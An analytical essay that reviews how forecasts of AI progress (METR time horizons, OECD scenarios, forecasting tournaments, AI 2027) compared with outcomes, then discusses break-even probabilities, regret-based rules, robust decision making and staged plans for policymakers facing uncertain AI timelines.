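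The date of the failure depends on whether one uses the old or the new tasks. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, slightly above the plateau of 274. METR added that model on 19 December 2025, according to its update log, so the lower edge had arguably failed about two months before the OECD paper appeared. On the new tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, below the plateau of 428, so the lower edge held until Opus 4.6.

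Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in October 2025. They noted that if the trend continued, AI would reach the plateau of their lowest scenario in about six months, so that scenario required progress to stop almost at once. AI could still stall in 2027, but at a much higher level than they described.

The upper curves have done badly too. The table shows each OECD rule continued from August 2025 to November 2026, starting first from GPT-5's old horizon and then from its new one.

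| Scenario | 50% horizon, starting from 137 minutes | Starting from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Progress Slows | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| Progress Continues | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 11 hours | 18 hours |

The reported 27 hours is above all four curves. METR's tasks changed again between January and November, which may explain some of the excess. The accelerating scenario could still describe 2030 correctly, because its curve eventually rises without limit. But anyone who used it as an upper bound for short-term planning was probably wrong within 15 months.

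### The 2025 interval for the doubling time

METR's 2025 interval did come with a percentage, so it can be tested more strictly. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time between 2019 and early 2025. The interval has held up well as an estimate of the long-run trend. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, both on the old tasks and when it used the new tasks for recent models and kept the old results for the earliest ones.

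The interval failed as a forecast of later doubling times. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

The forecast can also be checked without estimating a new trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. Over 21 months, growth at METR's central estimate of the doubling time would have raised that to about 8 hours, and growth at the fast end of its interval to 13 hours. The reported horizon was 27 hours, which implies an average doubling time of about 133 days, well outside the interval.

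Sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap between 212 and 110 days, which is five times the standard error of about 20 days implied by the width of the interval. Mistakes in the human working times don't explain it either, since ErnestScribbler found that allowing for them changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

METR's January results show how much of the change in doubling time came from the new tasks and how much from the later period. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for systems since 2019 and 109 days for systems since 2024. On the new tasks, it was 89 days for systems since 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the later period accounts for about three-quarters of the total change and the new tasks for about a quarter. The interval was therefore wrong mainly because it was based on a constant growth rate, and the rate rose.

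Some of the rise during 2024 may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so a small improvement can quickly raise a system's horizon through that range. The best systems passed through it in 2024. But the growth from one hour to 27 hours was above that range, so this effect cannot explain the pace since early 2025.

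The research group Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, because developers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on a test that developers had not focused on, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The doubling time may therefore have fallen because developers changed how they train AI, which resampling the 2019–2025 results could not have predicted.

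Kwa and colleagues had noticed that recent systems were above the line, and they reported a separate doubling time for 2024. Extrapolating from the 143 days in their revised paper would have given about 22 hours for November 2026, the closest of their estimates to the outcome. Using the 104 days in their first version would have given 69 hours. A forecaster who had given some weight to each of these curves would have had a wider range that included the outcome.

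The original paper's 80% interval for a one-month horizon, which started in late 2028, also looks likely to miss. Going from 27 hours to one month (167 hours) requires 2.6 more doublings, which would take until about September 2027 at the November pace.

### Forecasts of benchmarks and mathematics

METR derived its interval from data, but forecasters who relied more on judgement made similar errors in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for forecasts on many subjects, including AI. Its 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compared some of these forecasts with what happened. Three AI questions were about the best systems' scores by mid-2025 on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding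 long texts). A fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Question | Probability superforecasters gave to what happened | Probability experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, including those on other subjects, so the superforecasters' disadvantage was specific to AI. Better language models drove all four results, so the misses should not count as separate failures.

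Forecasters had also underestimated progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores for June 2022, and he reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They were too optimistic only about how well image classifiers would withstand deliberately misleading inputs.

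The institute's newer panel, LEAP, asks mostly about 2030 and later, so few of its AI forecasts can be scored yet. One that already looks too slow is the median expert's even chance that an AI system would have an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' median year was 2028. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours, less than one doubling short of eight hours. If METR measures eight hours in 2027, the experts' median will have been about three years late, though that date may still fall inside many experts' ranges.

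### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake, at least at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with events and calculated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

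The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by category, they found that events had moved at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, but the average over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. They prefer the grouped figures, though they were grading their own work and readers could reasonably choose a different average. By all of these measures, events moved more slowly than the scenario predicted.

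The grading can't show whether the forecasters' uncertainty was too narrow, because a scenario gives one path and no range. It does help adjust the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* placed the year-long transition from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

METR then found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This comparison covers only the speed-up due to AI, so it does not contradict the slower pace of the graded predictions.

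It does count against the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. In that August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that better modelling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. One surprise of this size does not prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since outcomes with a 4% chance do occur. But the simulated range probably left out something important, and the group has begun to look for errors in the model.

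Forecasts have so far erred in both directions. Superforecasters and the trend line predicted too little progress. The fast scenario predicted too much for 2025, but AI then sped up research in 2026 more than its writers expected. Most of the ranges needed to be wider, since moving every forecast earlier would not have corrected both kinds of error.

### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Judgement-based ranges have been too narrow in almost every field where researchers have checked. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked business students for ranges that should have contained the correct answer 98% of the time. More than a third of the correct answers fell outside the students' ranges, instead of 2%. After the students saw their results and tried again, the share fell to roughly a fifth, which was still far too high.

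Questions with known answers might be a poor guide to forecasting. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked American finance executives for 80% ranges for future stock market returns, and only 36% of the ranges contained the actual return. These executives knew the subject and had decades of past returns to look at, while a forecaster of AI in 2030 has no comparable history.

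In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) found that some people's ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. People did better when asked for the low and high values separately, which suggests that forecasters should estimate each percentile by itself instead of adding a margin to a best guess.

If an AI forecaster's range were also only 40% as wide as it should be, it would need to be two and a half times as wide. On a logarithmic scale, that would change Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours to about 7 to 86 hours. There is no good reason to correct Cotra's range this way, since it seems to have worked. The correction might suit a forecaster with no record and little practice, but the right correction for long-range AI forecasts is unknown.

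Training also helps with probabilities of single events. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of instruction improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a tournament on world politics. The instruction included how to look for similar past cases and average several estimates. Those forecasters could learn from hundreds of questions that resolved within months, which is difficult to reproduce for forecasts about 2030. Forecasters of AI can at least practise on next quarter's benchmark results, although a good short-term record does not show that they have chosen the right curve for the long term.

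### What revisions can show

Forecasters will revise their probabilities many times long before 2030, and those revisions are also evidence of how well calibrated they are. A probability must equal the average of its possible future values, so a calibrated forecaster's revisions to the chance of a fixed event average zero over many cases.

Their size has a limit as well. If the probability today is p, the expected total of the squared revisions, up to the day the answer is known, is p(1 − p). For a 30% forecast, this is 0.21. Suppose the answer arrives all at once. The forecast jumps by 0.7 with a chance of 30% or falls by 0.3 with a chance of 70%:

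0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

If a forecaster updates rationally, the expected total of squared revisions to their mean for a quantity such as an arrival date can't exceed the variance of their original distribution. When news arrives gradually, there are more revisions, but the expected total stays the same. One forecast can exceed the limit by chance, but if the average over many forecasts is well above it, the forecaster is overreacting to news or was too sure at the start. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) develop this into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

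AI forecasters mostly publish medians, which can drift predictably even when the forecaster has made no mistake. If a technology has a constant 13% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is always about five years. Each year it fails to arrive, the median date becomes a year later, and when it does arrive, the date jumps to the present. Someone who saw only the delays would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was biased.

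The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence will arrive have moved, based on the AI Futures Project's history. The April 2026 entries are calculated from the shift of about 1.5 years that the project reported for both forecasters.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
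| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by a total of 29 years. That looks like repeated underreaction, and Lifland wrote in 2022 of having "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU. But if each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would still happen about one time in 16. Lifland then moved the median later twice, partly because of corrections to the group's model.

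Kokotajlo's early entries are even weaker evidence. The first two are rough conversions from probabilities for 2040, and the one for November 2020 refers to a "point of no return", not artificial general intelligence. Changes to medians in the 2030s and beyond also matter less than they seem to, because a median of 2060 on a very flat distribution can move by a decade when the forecaster shifts only a few percentage points of probability.

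Surveys of AI researchers have also shifted towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The respondents were partly different, and the wording of the question alone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so these changes are not equivalent to one forecaster revising an estimate. Surveys, prediction markets and individual forecasters all responded to many of the same advances, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a shared bias than if they had responded to different ones.

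The November 2026 revision can be tested more directly because it includes a probability for a fixed date. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th percentile for full coding automation, an easier milestone, was mid-2027 and the median was early 2032. Interpolating between those dates gives about a 14% chance of coding automation before 2028, so the chance of the harder milestone must have been lower.

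If a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability p, the chance that their estimate ever reaches r or higher is at most p/r. A forecast that starts at 14% therefore has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 35%, and at most a 22% chance of reaching 65%. A revision of this size is surprising but not strong evidence of poor calibration, especially since the group's forecasts have assumed no deliberate slowdown since mid-2026, which by itself makes early dates more likely.

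The revision also depends heavily on a range with no stated probability. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up at Anthropic of between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that speed-up on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that reproduces the group's factor of 1.7, the speed-up due to AI could be between 1.2 and 2.4 times. If the true value is near the low end, the August model might not have been badly wrong.

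Forecasters could make future revisions much easier to judge by publishing the probability of the same few events every quarter, with fixed definitions and dates. A series such as "chance of an Automated Coder before 2030" would end at 0% or 100%, and anyone could compare its movements with the limit of p(1 − p).

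## What decision-makers need from a range

Governments have to approve budgets long before a forecaster's revisions show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Some officials will have to choose using scenarios without probabilities. Whether they can choose well depends on how the costs of their options compare in each scenario.

### Two policies and three scenarios

Suppose a health ministry is deciding in 2027 whether to replace its hospitals' ageing computer systems, because AI may make cyberattacks much cheaper by 2032. It can replace them now, or wait and deal with attacks as they come. The table gives invented total costs in billions of dollars, including damage from attacks.

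| Policy | Slow AI progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Wait | 1 | 4 | 20 |

If one policy cost less in every scenario, the ministry could choose it without probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus among researchers that a decision-maker should discard any option that another one beats in this way. But here, waiting costs less in two scenarios and much more in the third.

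The ministry can weight each cost by the probability of its scenario and add up the results to get an expected cost. Two plausible sets of weights lead to opposite choices:

| Slow, steady, fast | Expected cost of replacing now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 5.3 | **4.1** |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | **5.9** | 8.2 |

But the ministry does not need exact weights. Compared with waiting, replacing now costs $4 billion more if progress is slow and $1 billion more if it is steady, and it saves $12 billion if progress is fast. If the three probabilities are s, m and f, replacing now has the lower expected cost when

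12f > 4s + m

The *break-even probability* is the value of f, the probability of fast progress, above which replacing the systems becomes better than waiting. It is 25% if all the remaining probability is on slow progress, and about 8% if all the remaining probability is on steady progress. The ministry should therefore replace the systems if fast progress has more than a 25% chance and wait if fast progress has less than about an 8% chance, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between slow and steady progress.

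Two advisers who put the probability of fast progress at 30% and 70% would give the ministry the same advice about the hospitals, despite their large disagreement about AI. Advisers who say 5% and 30% would recommend different policies, so the ministry needs to find out why they disagree. A forecaster who refuses to give a probability may still be willing to say whether it is above one in four, which could be enough for the ministry to decide.

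### Choosing by regret

Some decision rules use no probabilities. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario would have done. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), theorists of policy choice have since 2004 used the minimax approach, usually applied to regret, more than any other.

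| Policy | Regret if slow | Regret if steady | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now | 4 | 1 | 0 | **4** |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Minimax regret favours replacing now. But with only two policies, it always picks the one with the lower expected cost when the two scenarios where the policies' regrets are largest each get a 50% probability. Here those scenarios are slow and fast progress. An official who gives fast progress a 5% chance should find that weighting hard to accept. Dominitz and Manski consider minimax regret, expected cost and planning for the worst case all reasonable, and say that decision theory does not single out any as best.

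The choice also depends on which scenarios are included. Suppose the ministry adds one in which AI-designed software soon makes the new hospital systems useless, so that replacing now costs $25 billion and waiting costs $10 billion. The largest regret from replacing now rises to $15 billion, and the rule then favours waiting, even if everyone thinks the new scenario is very unlikely. Dropping the fast-progress scenario from the original list would also favour waiting, because waiting is cheaper in the other two.

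In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of decision rule can matter. They combined published models into 100 versions of the climate and the economy, calculated the best emissions path for each, and tested every path in every version. The path chosen by minimax regret reached full decarbonization by 2050. The path with the best average result, counting all versions as equally likely, took nearly 30 years longer.

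The cause was that errors in one direction were worse than errors in the other, as they were for the hospital ministry. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much too little.

But attitudes to the worst case may not explain the whole 30 years, because choosing the path with the lowest average regret also led to decarbonization in 2050. By the textbook definition, that path should also have the best average result, so the calculations must differ in some other way. One difference is that the regret rules were limited to the 100 paths, while the equal-weights calculation could produce a new one.

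### What planners do without weights

Critics of scenarios presented without probabilities worry that planners will assign poor ones themselves. Planners might treat all the scenarios as equally likely, choose the middle one because it feels comfortable, or plan for the most vivid one.

The evidence is best for equal weights. Rennels and colleagues describe averaging models with equal probabilities as a usual way to combine them, but object that analysts often have some reason to think one model likelier than another. The result also depends on how the forecaster divides the future into scenarios. In the hospital example, equal weights favour replacing now. If the forecaster split slow progress into three scenarios with identical costs, the weight on fast progress would fall from a third to a fifth, and waiting would become slightly cheaper than replacing now, even though nothing about AI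 had changed.

The evidence that planners favour the comfortable middle of a range is much weaker. In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues warn planners against relying on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", but give no data on how often planners do so. At least one planner, the UK's health department, kept the most extreme of the national scenarios.

The evidence on how vivid scenarios affect people's decisions is mainly anecdotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal reports seeing people base life decisions on the AI 2027 scenario. A writer who defended such decisions searched for examples and found people saving less or delaying having children. *AI 2027* came with numerical forecasts, so publishing probabilities evidently does not prevent people from acting on a scenario in this way. Sarma and colleagues argue that when a government fails to prepare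 for AI, the harm is visible and people can trace it to a decision, while nobody can count the innovations that a premature regulation prevented.

### Robust decision making

Since the 1990s, researchers at RAND have developed *robust decision making*, a method for finding good plans without first agreeing on probabilities. It grew out of arguments there about combat simulations, which were too unreliable to predict a war but might still show how a plan could fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that searching for better predictions can do harm on problems like climate change, and that analysts should aim for better decisions instead.

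The analysis begins with one or more proposed plans. A computer simulates each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and records the futures in which the plan misses its goals. The analysts then look for simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes. For the hospitals, one such condition might be "attack tools become cheap before the ministry can hire enough engineers". These conditions become the scenarios, so each scenario describes a weakness in a particular plan. The analysts revise the plan, often by adding actions to take if a warning sign appears, and test it again.

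A robust plan does tolerably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. Analysts often look for the plan whose regret stays below a set limit in the most futures. This gives the worst case less influence than minimax regret does. But it also weights every simulated future equally, so a sample with many futures where progress is slow will favour plans that suit slow progress.

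An early study by Robalino and Lempert shows how the method can handle this problem. They compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they selected 1,611 combinations that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Emissions by the middle of the 21st century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these combinations.

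The tax alone and the combined policy consistently did better than the other two. The tax alone was better if climate damage was low and new technologies spread easily, and the combination was better otherwise. Robalino and Lempert then did a break-even calculation with two probabilities instead of one: the probability of high climate damage and the probability of obstacles to new technology. They charted which policy was best for each pair of probabilities, so readers could find the best policy given their own beliefs.

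The method shows which probabilities matter and roughly how precise they have to be, though the final choice still depends on them. Applying it to AI would be harder, because analysts need a model of how a policy changes the outcome. They can use METR's trend line to estimate when AI systems might complete month-long tasks, but not how much damage new hospital computers would prevent.

### Flexible plans and triggers

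Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also recommend favouring flexible plans and deciding in advance what evidence would prompt a reassessment. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting of their review, while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The recommendations are based on argument, not on tests of how such plans perform.

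The hospital ministry could follow this advice with a third policy, which is to design the new systems and hire engineers now but buy the equipment only if AI progress passes a chosen threshold.

| Policy | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Wait | 1 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Replace in stages | 2 | 4 | 10 | **2** |

The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected cost under both earlier sets of weights, at $3.6 billion and $5.4 billion. Adding this flexible option makes the choice much less sensitive to the weights. Waiting is still cheaper if slow progress is more than ten times as likely as fast progress, and replacing now can be cheaper only if fast progress has more than a one-in-three chance.

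This advantage depends on catching the trigger. If missing it in the fast scenario raises the cost of the staged plan to $21 billion, the staged plan beats replacing now under the second set of weights only when the chance of missing the trigger is below about 15%.

The trigger must also leave enough time to act. Suppose that attacks become dangerous when AI systems reach a time horizon of 1,000 hours, and that buying and installing the equipment takes two years. If the horizon doubles every 212 days, as METR estimated in 2025, it grows 11-fold in two years, so the ministry must start when it reaches about 90 hours. If it doubles about every 110 days, the pace as of November 2026, it grows 100-fold, and the ministry must start at about 10 hours, a level AI systems had already passed by early 2026. A flexible plan therefore still needs a forecast, because a trigger based on the wrong doubling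 time can come too late.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other remarkable thresholds without dramatic policy changes, and people may dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it. They want a trigger to start a review, which is sensible if the review is quick. In the hospital example, a 110-day review would last a full doubling time.

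They suggest basing different policies on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before anyone deploys the systems. Help for displaced workers can respond to job losses, although governments must set up the programmes years earlier. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast. For security, they also say governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early.

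That advice gives early dates extra weight without specifying how much. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that when one mistake is much worse than the other, planners who take this reasoning far enough can justify almost any precaution. A break-even probability limits this by setting how likely fast progress must be before a precaution is worthwhile. The table shows that a 2% chance is too low to justify replacing the ministry's hospital systems immediately.

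*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to decisions within an AI company. It treats a broad range of dates for very capable AI as plausible, including dates before 2030. Developers should therefore have safety measures they can apply at any time, even while pursuing foundational research that may take many years to produce results.

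### The dispute over acting on weak models

titotal's advice to plan for extreme uncertainty came with a warning against actions that would go badly wrong if the forecast behind them did. The forum discussion below titotal's critique turned to whether anyone can follow this advice without a forecast.

Ben West, a commenter, asked which model people should use instead if none had the validation titotal wanted. Gregory Lewis replied that titotal had suggested robust planning as an alternative. He added that anyone who preferred models should use many of them, including some in which progress stops, and give the *AI 2027* model very little weight. Another commenter denied that a poor model is always better than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

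Lifland mostly agreed that people should avoid actions that would turn out badly if powerful AI took a long time to arrive. But he thought it was hard to plan robustly without at least a vague idea of how likely different futures were, and he pointed out that titotal had not said how likely powerful AI was by 2030.

Lifland's point is strong when the available plans have very different results. But titotal could answer it without publishing a full forecast. For any particular decision, titotal would only need to say whether the probability of early powerful AI was above or below the break-even value.

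The writer who had collected the examples of changed life plans objected more broadly that staying in the same job and saving as usual is also a bet on slow progress. Most people are doing almost nothing about AI, so a warning against overreacting may be aimed at the wrong group. The writer also considered most of the changes reasonable and fairly easy to reverse. That seems right for a few years of lower savings, but delaying children can have permanent consequences.

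The same writer doubted that any plan in AI policy would work well under every timeline. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years might join a government immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert. Doing half of each could be worse than committing to either. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, similarly concludes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners eventually have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

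titotal's advice is therefore good when a staged or reversible option exists, as it does for the hospitals and for many personal decisions. When every option commits the decision-maker for years, avoiding a forecast only hides the one behind the choice.

### Spreading effort across dates

Members of a group can prepare for different dates, which a single person often cannot do. The philosopher Toby Ord advocates this in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to have "short timelines" or "long timelines", so people should spread their probability widely and plan for the whole range.

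Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He expects some government ministers to treat such a wide range as permission to believe whichever date they like. Others may wait for the uncertainty to shrink, which will probably happen only when it is too late to do much.

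Planning for the single most likely period is also a mistake. Ord divides one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term, which gives a 28% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later or never. Someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

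Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for early dates. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on those dates and neglected projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He estimates that a book that needs five years to have an effect has about a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value.

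The same reasoning gives a simple break-even rule. If a long project has a probability q of coming too late, and a short project does not, the long one must be at least 1/(1 − q) times as valuable if it arrives in time:

| Chance of coming too late | How much more valuable the long project must be |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |

Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so many long projects would pass at 20% and some even at 50%. He adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now, while few people do it, so slow projects have to meet a higher standard.

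Some readers of the essay disagreed about the balance. One gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and argued that most people should still focus on early dates. This reader thought that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI arrives early. If so, a group should put more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify. Each group would have to check whether this holds for its own projects. For example, evaluation methods for today's AI systems could become obsolete within a few years, while a trained team of evaluators could probably adapt.
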